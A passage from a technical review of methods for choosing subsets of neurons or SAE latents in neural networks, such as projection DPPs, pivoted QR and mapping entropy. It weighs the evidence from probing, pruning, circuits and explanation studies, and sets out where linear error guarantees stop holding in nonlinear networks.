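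More recent evidence comes from text embeddings, the vectors that a model outputs to represent a whole text. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Takeshita and colleagues in which randomly removing up to half of the coordinates did little harm to search and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports negligible losses for embeddings from large language models after keeping only about the first 128 coordinates, less than 4% of the total. Search and similarity judgments were more sensitive to the reduction than classification. But embedding coordinates are model outputs, so these results may not hold for MLP neurons.

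*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) compares selected and random MLP neurons in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its probes use activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model will answer a factual question falsely. To rank the neurons, the method averages a quantity derived from each neuron's activation separately over true and false answers, then multiplies the difference between the two averages by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. This ranking uses labels, unlike a selection made from X alone.

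The table shows how well the probes separated true from false answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each set contained several thousand neurons, equal to the number of coordinates in the residual stream.

| Input to the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Highest-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
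| Residual stream after the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Random neurons did slightly better than the highest-ranked ones in all three models. The lowest-ranked neurons were almost useless, so a large set can still fail. Random sets succeed because informative neurons are common enough that every large draw includes many of them.

The ranking may have done worse than the random sets because it scores each neuron separately. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons in later layers carry overlapping information. The repulsion in a DPP is designed to prevent such overlap, so a DPP might improve on such a ranking. However, the random sets were also spread more evenly over the layers, which alone could explain the small difference.

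With 4 to 256 neurons, the ranking did better. For each size, Derogar Odolou and colleagues drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. Without this matching, a selection method could beat random choice merely by avoiding the first layers, whose neurons contain little information about whether the answer will be true. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size, with the largest advantage for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they had an advantage up to 64 neurons in Mistral, a slight one up to 128 in Llama, and none at any size in Qwen.

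Two other studies also found useful information in neurons that no method had picked as the best. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), random sets of neurons from medical language models predicted false answers with scores of 0.76 to 0.86 on the same scale. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranks all 352,256 MLP neurons of Llama 2 7B by how well they indicate a language skill, then trains a probe on each successive group of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the last groups did better than the random baseline. Many different small sets of neurons can therefore support a good probe, so success with one set is weak evidence that its neurons are special.

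### Selection by mapping entropy

Mele and colleagues select neurons without labels, as the projection DPP does, but they use a different measure of lost information. They record only whether each activation is positive or negative, so every input gives a pattern of signs φ, which occurs with some frequency p(φ). If one keeps only some of the neurons, patterns that differ only in the dropped neurons become indistinguishable. The method divides the total frequency of each such group equally among its patterns, which gives a second set of frequencies q(φ). The mapping entropy is

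Σ p(φ) log(p(φ)/q(φ)),

summed over all patterns. A low value means that equal division nearly restores the original frequencies.

In an example with three neurons, neurons 1 and 2 always have the same sign, which is positive on half of the inputs. Neuron 3 is positive on 90% of the inputs, independently of the others. Keeping neurons 1 and 3 distinguishes all four patterns that occur, so the mapping entropy is 0. Keeping neurons 1 and 2 merges each pattern of frequency 0.45 with one of frequency 0.05, which gives a mapping entropy of 0.37. In this comparison, choosing the neurons with the lower mapping entropy avoids duplicates, as a DPP does.

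But keeping neuron 3 alone also gives a mapping entropy of 0, even though neuron 3 provides no information about neurons 1 and 2. Mapping entropy is above 0 only when merged patterns differ in frequency. Here they are equally frequent, so dividing their total equally recovers each frequency exactly. A selection with the lowest possible mapping entropy can therefore have a large reconstruction error.

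This affects the interpretation of Mele and colleagues' first test, which uses the same teacher–student setting as the pruning theory. The student had five copies of each teacher neuron, giving ten neurons in the case with two teacher neurons and 25 in the case with five. When the copies were exact, the subsets with one copy of each teacher neuron had the lowest mapping entropy. However, the teacher neurons in this test have independent signs, each positive half of the time, so all sign patterns are equally likely and every subset would have a mapping entropy of zero with unlimited data. The subsets with one copy of each teacher neuron rank lowest only because their mapping entropy is exactly zero in any finite sample, while sampling noise makes the values of some others slightly positive.

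The result was indeed fragile. In the student with ten neurons, small differences between the copies were enough to make the best pair come from the same group. In students trained on the teacher, Mele and colleagues had to keep four of ten neurons, or 15 of 25, to represent all the teacher neurons equally. They interpret these larger numbers as a measure of how much the copies still vary.

The second test used a network with 30 hidden neurons that classified synthetic signals by how quickly they varied. Training produced 15 "localised" neurons, which respond to a small part of the signal, and 15 "oscillatory" neurons, whose weights alternate in sign across it. Either group alone could separate the two classes. Early in training, the method selected almost only localised neurons. By the end, it still did so when selecting very few neurons, but when selecting ten or more it chose almost only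 oscillatory ones. The method can therefore reveal a change in how a layer represents its inputs, but it may leave out one of the two main kinds of neuron.

Mele and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons preserve the network's performance by removing all the others and adjusting only the output bias. Removing neurons shifted the outputs, so without this adjustment all the reduced networks would have performed close to chance. They compared the selections with random subsets of the same size. On the synthetic signals, selections of 8 and 12 neurons were more accurate than a typical random subset. The advantage was smaller for 15 and 18 neurons and disappeared at 22 of 30. They also trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to distinguish shifted images of the digits 1 and 7. On this task, selections of 3 to 12 neurons were usually much more accurate than most random subsets, but the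 difference faded for larger selections.

This is better evidence than the teacher–student test for choosing neurons without labels, because the selected neurons keep their original weights. But the networks had only 30 hidden neurons, and the only comparison was with random subsets. It is unknown whether mapping entropy selects better neurons than a projection DPP or pivoted QR.

### What pruning and probing can show

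A successful refit shows that the removed activations were nearly linear combinations of the remaining ones, at least in the directions that affect the next layer, but the original network may still depend on the removed neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and feed the same output with weights 1 and 3. If the second is removed, a refit gives the first a weight of 4 and leaves the output unchanged. Without the refit, the output would lose three quarters of its value. Anyone who reads the weights after the refit would also attribute the effect of both neurons to the first.

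Ablating neurons in the original network can lead to very different conclusions from probing. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) switched off 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when the neurons were chosen at random, but by 45% to 70% when they were the most highly connected in a graph computed from the model's behaviour on web text. A model may therefore depend heavily on a few neurons even when useful information is spread over many.

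Showing that selected neurons have a causal effect does not show that the selection is unique either. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) finds that small sets of neurons chosen with a sparse probe affect false answers more than random neurons from the same layers do, but that other selections are possible. Neurons within a set can also substitute for one another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links six neurons to the use of "an" before a vowel, and removing any one of them barely changes the model's predictions.

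None of these experiments tests the projection DPP for interpretability. A limited search of preprints found no study that uses it to sample neurons based on a network's activations and then tests whether those neurons help people understand the network. Tran and colleagues' review discusses the projection DPP for column selection and DPPs for pruning, but in separate sections and with different kernels. The closest precedents, DIVNET and the work of Chee and colleagues, are meant to make networks smaller. DIVNET uses a DPP with another kernel, and Chee and colleagues select columns of activations with pivoted QR.

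A direct test would compare the DPP with uniform random draws from the same layer at small k, where the choice of neurons still matters. If the test includes a refit, the random subsets need one too. Ablations would have to use the original weights, because refitting may give a neuron functions that other neurons had before.

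## Whether the selected units can be interpreted and are faithful to the model

The bound of k + 1 times PCA's error holds for every matrix, including one whose columns have no interpretable meaning. For example, if Q is a random d × d rotation matrix, each column of XQ mixes all d neurons with arbitrary weights. But XQ has the same singular values as X, so PCA leaves the same error, and k columns of XQ drawn by the projection DPP satisfy the same bound. A low error therefore cannot show that the selected neurons are meaningful, and whether a person can interpret them depends on the neurons themselves.

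A rotation does change the leverage scores. With k = 50 and d = 4,096, a random rotation gives scores with a mean of about 0.012 and a standard deviation of about 0.0024. If the scores of the real neurons are much more unequal than this, the principal subspace lies unusually close to the axes of particular neurons. This check needs only Vₖ, but it does not test whether a neuron is interpretable either, because a neuron with huge activations will have a score near 1 whatever it responds to.

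### Privileged bases

Hidden MLP neurons differ from random mixtures of neurons because the network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. This makes them a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. For example, suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1 and the nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations are (1, 0), and rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the neurons of a hidden layer therefore generally changes the function the network computes.

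*ARO* (2026) explains that the usual normalisation step in modern transformers commutes with rotations. If someone rotates the residual stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Two copies of a model could therefore behave identically but give completely different lists of selected residual coordinates.

Training may nevertheless favour some residual coordinates. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, sets a separate step size for each parameter, so its result depends on the coordinates. In an experiment from *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates changed Adam's fitted matrix by about a third of its size, but changed the result of ordinary gradient descent only by rounding error. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024)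 reports that a small GPT-2 performed significantly worse when Adam trained it in rotated coordinates. Neither result shows that individual residual coordinates acquire a meaning. The hidden MLP activations are the safer choice for interpreting single columns.

Even with a privileged basis, a neuron can stand for several things. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that each neuron stands for one thing under strict conditions. It considers a network that learns to classify inputs generated from hidden variables. Each neuron of the optimal network encodes one variable if the network has exactly as many neurons as variables, its activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations.

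Their experiments also show that a linear measure provides little information about single neurons. They gave each trained network two scores, one that allowed any linear transformation of the activations and one that allowed only reordering and rescaling the neurons. All the networks scored almost perfectly on the first, but only networks with non-negative activations, trained on sparse variables, also came to score well on the second. In the others, the variables were all present but mixed across neurons. Reconstruction error is a measure of the first kind, because it allows any linear combination of the selected columns.

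### Superposition and nearly equal leverage scores

The usual argument against interpreting individual neurons is that a layer may have far fewer neurons than the network has features to represent. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) attributes polysemantic neurons, which activate in several semantically distinct contexts, to superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) explains that superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap. The paper also cites work suggesting that neurons can become polysemantic incidentally, so a polysemantic neuron alone does not prove that the layer has too few neurons for its features.

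Superposition affects the selection itself, as well as what the selected neurons mean. Suppose that a layer represents m features with random directions a₁, …, a_m of length one. The activations on one token are

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_m a_m,

where most of the strengths sⱼ are zero. If the strengths are independent, average to zero and have the same mean square c, then over N tokens XᵀX is close to

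cN(a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + … + a_m a_mᵀ).

When m is much larger than d, the directions cover the space almost evenly, so the variance is similar in every direction. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the squared singular values average cNm/d and lie between about cN(√(m/d) − 1)² and cN(√(m/d) + 1)². The table applies this to a layer of 4,096 neurons and k = 50.

| Features per neuron | Largest squared singular value divided by the smallest | PCA with 50 components leaves at least |
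|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 97.3% |
| 25 | 2.25 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 98.5% |

The error guarantee with factor k + 1 is informative only if PCA explains more than 98% of the variance, but here it explains less than 3%.

The principal subspace is also random in this model, so the leverage scores are nearly equal, as they are after a random rotation. The repulsion is weak too, because two rows of V₅₀ are like two random directions in 50 dimensions. For 95% of pairs, the DPP lowers the chance of picking both by less than about 8%. The DPP is therefore almost the same as choosing 50 different neurons uniformly at random, and two draws would share 0.63 neurons on average. With 100 features per neuron, any such draw leaves about 98.8% unexplained, even though the error ratio is within 0.3% of 1.

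Real activations are less uniform than this, as the single dominant component in Pythia-160M showed. Features also differ in strength and frequency. A feature active on 10% of tokens contributes a thousand times as much to the sum of squares as an equally strong one active on one token in 10,000. It is more realistic to assume a few strong directions followed by a long, nearly flat tail. If k is larger than the number of strong directions, those directions determine some of the picks, and the rest are close to random.

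This limit applies to describing every token with the same k units. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic data with 1,024 sparse features in 256 dimensions, and an ordinary SAE explained about 99% of the variance. This was possible because an SAE uses different latents for different inputs, whereas PCA and column subset selection have to use the same k columns for every input.

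### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues show that neurons can nevertheless be good units for explaining a particular behaviour. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, using four kinds of sentence openings. The simplest are like "The parents", and others place a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each opening is paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. They used 300 pairs to rank the units and 40 others to evaluate the result.

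A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the model's verb preference with respect to the neuron's activation. This gradient comes from a version of the model with linearised nonlinearities and takes a single backward pass to compute. The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit, which is then evaluated in the original model with the activations of all other neurons replaced by their means.

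Besides faithfulness, they measure completeness:

(m(all except the set) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none)).

This time they ablate the circuit itself, and the ideal value is 0. A higher value means the remaining neurons can still produce part of the behaviour.

About 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP outputs and those of MLP activations. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the outputs, which put neurons at a disadvantage. With the older scoring method, integrated gradients, circuits of SAE latents were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. The linearised gradient removed this difference. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

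A projection DPP uses neither the task nor the gradient that identified these neurons. Choosing 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons uniformly at random would select an average of fewer than 0.1 neurons from the circuit. A DPP would have to do far better than that using variance alone, and nobody has tested whether it does. The counts are not strictly comparable, since the circuits count a neuron separately at each token position. For example, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three positions in the same circuit.

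Selecting diverse neurons can even reduce faithfulness. Suppose four neurons are exact copies with equal outgoing weights, and together they produce a behaviour. A projection DPP picks at most one of them. The selected copy reconstructs the other three perfectly, but if those three are held at their mean activations, it produces only a quarter of the behaviour. Its faithfulness is 0.25 and its completeness is 0.75. Ranking neurons by their effect on the output gives all four copies the same score, so it tends to select them together.

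A DPP may also select neurons that add little to an explanation. In a later experiment, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many token positions. Such neurons tend to have high leverage scores if their activations are large and the column means are not subtracted.

Many of the important neurons are hard to describe. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", a neuron can clearly affect the verb without having a label that explains how. One neuron activates on plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, is among the highest-scoring neurons for the subject, and its negative activations mark plural subjects in English. Yet its automatic description refers to the token "podem" (a Portuguese verb form) and to "direct references to objects or concepts". Other descriptions mention chemical production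 and the word "Times".

Some single neurons have a clear role. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 23 that seems to make the model name a capital. By scaling its activation, they could make the model name the state instead on most of 50 such questions. But the circuit for the Dallas question alone had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

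A circuit can also get a high faithfulness score by accident. If two neurons outside the circuit have effects that cancel out, ablating both leaves the output unchanged, while ablating only one changes it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a model built so that the true neurons are known, notes that faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablated neurons suppress the behaviour on balance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which the chosen parts must be sufficient whichever combination of the others is ablated, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. The paper applies this standard to pieces of weight matrices, partly because neurons do not always correspond to individual, interpretable computations. The same test would suit neurons selected by a DPP.

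### Neurons and transcoder latents

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a few active latents. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents are nearly copies of single neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its incoming and outgoing weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

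In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 6% of the latents in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Because they are active much more often than other latents, they account for 58% to 83% of all latent activity in these layers. But in Gemma 3 4B, they are almost absent from the early layers. Neurons are therefore more promising candidates in the second half of a model.

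Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons for each token. Without any correction, the squared error was larger than the variance of the block's output, and the model's predictions changed a great deal. They trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output. With this map, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the squared error was still much higher. This pattern held in several models. A lower reconstruction error therefore does not imply greater faithfulness, even between two methods applied to the same layer.

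Transcoders did better in two other comparisons. In the first, Gemma Scope transcoders supported more accurate circuit diagrams than neurons did at practical sizes of 10 to 100 active units per token. In the second, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best single neurons separated texts with and without the phrase with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But in the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder latents were responding to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neurons in almost none. So a probe can work very well on a neuron whose main role is something else.

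### Selecting SAE latents instead

Someone who doubts that neurons are the right units to interpret could apply the projection DPP to SAE latents, using a table of activations with one column per latent instead of one per neuron. The error bound then applies to the latent activations. The error in the model's own activations also depends on the SAE's decoder and its reconstruction error.

For very sparse latents, the DPP may not add much. If no two latents are ever active on the same token, their columns are perpendicular, and each principal direction is a single latent. The k latents with the longest columns have a leverage score of 1 and all the others have 0, so every draw selects the same k latents. For example, if three latents have squared column lengths of 9, 4 and 1, the DPP with k = 2 always picks the first two. Ranking the latents by column length gives the same result with less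 computation. The DPP becomes useful when latents often occur together or duplicate one another.

Oozeer and colleagues use column lengths in this way to train SAEs. They start from BatchTopK, an SAE that keeps the largest latent activations across a batch of tokens. They argue that rare but very strong latents can crowd out more useful ones. Their variant, Sampled-SAE, first scores each latent over the batch and keeps a pool of Kℓ latents, where K is the average number of active latents per token. BatchTopK then chooses only from this pool. A small ℓ makes the tokens in a batch share a few latents, and a large ℓ gives ordinary BatchTopK.

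Oozeer and colleagues compare four scores: the column length, its square, an entropy that measures how evenly a latent's activity is spread, and a uniform score as the baseline. The length and its square always rank latents in the same order, so using both effectively tests one rule twice. They describe the length as a fast approximation to leverage scores and leave true leverage scores to future work. The two can differ considerably. In the four-neuron example, the neuron with a leverage score of 1 had a shorter column than two neurons with scores of 1/2.

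Their argument for using the column length also contains an arithmetic mistake. They say that a latent with activation 10 on half the inputs scores higher than one with activation 100 on 5% of them. Over 1,000 inputs, the sums of squares are 50,000 and 500,000, so the rare latent has the longer column. In their experiments, they nevertheless found two to three times as many frequently active latents with the length-based scores as with BatchTopK.

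No setting was best on every measure. On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, small pools chosen by column length improved probes that use only five latents. They also reduced absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. Ordinary BatchTopK had the lowest reconstruction error and did at least as well on automated interpretability scores. Because the method changes SAE training, the experiment does not show which latents to pick from an SAE that is already trained.

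It is also uncertain whether frequently active latents are good ones to study. Oozeer and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that latents active on more than 10% of tokens can represent meaningful things, such as position in the context. But *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost none of the high-frequency latents in a protein model had a crisp interpretation. In its test, a judge had to find the one example out of five that did not belong to a latent, and the latent passed if the judge was right at least half the time. Frequent activity lengthens a latent's column, so a selection based on variance could favour the latents that fail such a test.

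### Whether the same latents appear again

A model's neurons are fixed once it is trained. Two DPP draws may select different sets of neurons, but both sets come from the same list. Retraining an SAE, however, can change the list of features available for selection.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A latent counted as recovered if its incoming and outgoing weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. The table gives the share of latents recovered for two kinds of SAE with different numbers of latents, both trained on Gemma 2 2B.

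| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even with 5 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. SAEs with similar errors can have very different units, as can DPP draws. One weakly matched pair consisted of a latent for the word "average" and one for mathematical formatting.

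Changing only the random seed also changes the latents. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learned substantially different features. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that recur across runs. Different runs may therefore find the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

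Latents that match neurons are much more stable across training seeds than other latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 latents, about 94% of the neuron-matching latents had a close match in the other run, compared with about 9% of the rest. With a million latents, the figures were 91% and 1%. This strongly supports treating neurons as units that different researchers can find again, but a reproducible neuron may still be hard to understand.

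Recovering the true units is difficult even when they exist. In the model from *Sparse Transformer*, each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder's vectors matched the true ones better than an SAE's, with an average cosine similarity 53% higher. The SAE used only the MLP's outputs, while the transcoder also learned how they depended on its inputs. A DPP applied to the neurons themselves would not have to recover these vectors, because it starts from the real units.

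### Testing explanations of single neurons

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look easier to interpret than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily the examples for one unit can be told apart from those for another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when only the top examples were used, but noticeably worse when examples came from the whole range of activations, because neurons' weaker activations fall into several separate groups.

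*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations over the whole range of activations. The researchers chose 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers and used five methods to generate short descriptions of each neuron. Paid raters then marked which images contained the described concept. If a description is good, these marks should correlate with the neuron's activations over all images. The best method's average correlation was only about 0.19, so its descriptions accounted for roughly 4% of the variance in the activations.

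Part of the problem is the raters, who made mistakes on about 13% of images in a preliminary test. Another part is the use of a single concept to describe each neuron. In an automated version of the test on one of the classifiers, the best single-concept descriptions had a correlation of 0.30, and weighted combinations averaging fewer than two concepts per neuron raised it to 0.35. The low correlations are still a concern for DPP selections because the tested neurons were random, and a DPP's picks would also be close to random where leverage scores are nearly equal.

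Selecting neurons with clear responses may help interpretation more than selecting diverse ones. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is much higher than their median, which suggests that they respond much more strongly to certain inputs. The method proposes concepts for each neuron, generates new images of these concepts and checks whether the neuron responds. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, its concepts activated the neuron 86% of the time, compared with 45% to 58% for concepts from earlier methods. The comparison does not show how much of this improvement comes from leaving out neurons with unclear responses.

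One could apply the same filter before a DPP, removing the neurons without a clear preference and then drawing a diverse subset from the rest. The bound would then apply only to the remaining columns, since the removed neurons might contain patterns that no remaining neuron can reproduce.

Units that respond to only one concept are rare in at least one other kind of model. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) searched the embeddings of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for coordinates that respond to particular medical diagnosis codes. Most coordinates were not selective, and the highest selectivity score was 0.73, where 1 means that a coordinate is associated with a single code. The best match was statistically significant in only two of four prediction tasks. But these are embedding coordinates, not hidden MLP neurons, so the architecture gives less reason to expect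 them to be selective.

Automated interpretability scores for SAE latents need similar caution. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, these scores can be similar whether or not the model has been trained. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found some latents with wrong automatic labels and others that predicted a category well but were unrelated to its meaning. In 79% of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons, SAEs trained on a more diverse sample of activations scored higher than SAEs trained on a random sample of the same size. The diverse samples usually led to worse reconstruction, so a higher interpretability score can come with a less accurate account of the model.

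## Where the linear guarantees stop applying to a nonlinear network

The error bounds for the projection DPP end at the layer from which it picks the neurons. Later layers turn that layer's activations into an output, and they can turn a small error into a large one. Let f be the function that the later layers compute, x the activations on one input and x̂ their reconstruction from the selected neurons. The function has a Lipschitz bound L if

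‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖

for every pair x and x̂, and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. Squaring both sides and averaging over the N inputs shows that the mean squared change in the output is at most L²E(S)/N. For the projection DPP, the average over draws is at most L²(k + 1)E_PCA(k)/N. In a transformer, x has to hold the activations on all the tokens of a text, since attention lets an error on one token affect the others.

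### The size of the Lipschitz constant

If the later layers are linear, L is the largest singular value of their combined matrix, and the bound is often useful. For a stack of nonlinear layers, the simplest way to bound L is to multiply the bounds of the individual layers. Thirty layers with a bound of 1.5 each give L ≈ 190,000 and L² ≈ 37 billion.

The problem is worse in real transformers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the weight matrices small throughout training so that they could compute a Lipschitz bound for the finished model. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

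This number is an upper limit, and the model's actual sensitivity is probably far lower. On one batch of text, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from the worst case. But finding the true constant is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, according to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026). Standard self-attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs, because the constant grows without limit as the inputs get larger (*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, 2025). Any bound therefore has to assume a maximum input size.

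A hard gate has no finite Lipschitz constant, even for small inputs. Suppose the output is h₁ when h₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The activations (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001) are 0.002 apart, but their outputs differ by 1, or 500 times as much. This ratio grows without bound as the two values of h₂ approach 0 from opposite sides.

Mixture-of-experts models contain gates of this kind. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores many small subnetworks, called experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two software systems running Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same texts. The systems' results differ only through numerical effects such as rounding, but about 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert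 in at least one layer.

Most of these switches did little harm. The KL divergence between the two systems' predictions, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged about 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no routers. However, a token's probability differed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often in the model with routers. An infinite Lipschitz constant therefore rules out a guarantee, but the typical output may still be right. Leaving out neurons changes the activations far more than rounding does, so it would probably cause more switches.

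### Failures that also affect linear readouts

Selection based on variance can fail even without nonlinearity, because a linear readout may depend on a low-variance direction that the selection misses. The excess-risk bound for linear regression does not rule out this failure, since it gives no guarantee for a label that depends on a direction PCA discards.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in a network trained to classify each input in two independent ways, one based on a simple linear feature and the other on a complicated nonlinear feature. The network learned both classifications perfectly, and both were linear readouts from the same layer. Yet the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the nonlinear feature for only about 5%. The leading principal components separated the inputs clearly by the linear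 feature but hardly at all by the nonlinear one.

Choosing original neurons would not avoid the problem, because even the neurons that carried information about the hard feature usually had more of their variance explained by the easy one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. Variance therefore partly reflects a network's training history rather than how much the output depends on a feature.

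In a failure like this, multiplying each neuron's activations by a suitable weight can make the important direction large enough for the selection to keep it. Nonlinearity can cause errors that such weights do not correct.

### Two examples

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and consider the gate above with h₁ = 10z₁ and h₂ = 0.1z₂. The variances are 100 and 0.01, so h₁ explains 99.99% of the total. With k = 1, the DPP always picks h₁, and its error equals PCA's. But if we then replace h₂ with its mean of 0, the gate never opens and the output is 0 on every input.

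The true output has a mean square of 50, and the mean squared error is also 50. Holding h₂ slightly above 0 instead keeps the gate open, so the output is always h₁ and the mean squared error is again 50. The best prediction that uses only h₁ is h₁/2, with an error of 25. Half of the error therefore comes from the missing information about h₂, and the other half from running the later layer on a fixed value of h₂.

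Suppose instead that the output were the linear function h₁ + 100h₂. Replacing h₂ by its mean would then cause a mean squared error of 100² × 0.01 = 100, half of the output's variance. This failure is also serious, but one can calculate it from the activation error and the readout weights. With the gate, one cannot infer the output error from the same activation error of 0.01.

The other example uses a single standard normal variable z, with h₁ = z and h₂ = z² − 1. The two neurons are uncorrelated, because the average of z(z² − 1) is 0. Their variances are 1 and 2, so the first principal direction is h₂ alone. With k = 1 the DPP always picks h₂ and leaves a third of the variance unexplained, which again matches PCA.

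This choice loses the sign of z. Inputs with z = 2 and z = −2 both give h₂ = 3, so no decoder can distinguish them using h₂. Keeping h₁ would leave two thirds of the variance linearly unexplained, but h₁ determines both neurons exactly, since h₂ = h₁² − 1. The linear criterion selects the neuron that contains less information. The DPP's repulsion also does not account for this redundancy, so if a larger layer contains both neurons and k is large enough, the DPP may pick both, even though h₂ adds no information beyond h₁.

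### Rarely active units

A neuron with activation 1 on one token in 10,000 has the same sum of squares as a neuron with activation 0.01 on every token, so it will usually have a very low leverage score, however strongly it affects the output when it fires. In a sample of 10,000 independent tokens, there is a 37% chance that it never fires, in which case its leverage score is zero.

Removing an MLP block can harm a model's predictions much more on some tokens than on others. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) groups tokens by how many of seven "consensus" neurons agree in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, then removes the output of that layer's MLP block. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rises by 10.1% on tokens where all seven agree and by 43.3% on the 2.3% of tokens where none agree. A selection of neurons that reconstructs the layer well on average could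 fail on those few tokens, where the block matters most.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, finds that for rare tokens, GPT-2 XL and Pythia models use neurons beyond those that suffice for common ones. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that a small group of neurons becomes especially influential for rare tokens during training. These neurons may also be active on common tokens, so the results do not show that selecting neurons by variance would miss them. The evidence is weakest for the rarest tokens, which *Distributed Specialization* (2025) excludes from its analysis because they behave inconsistently.

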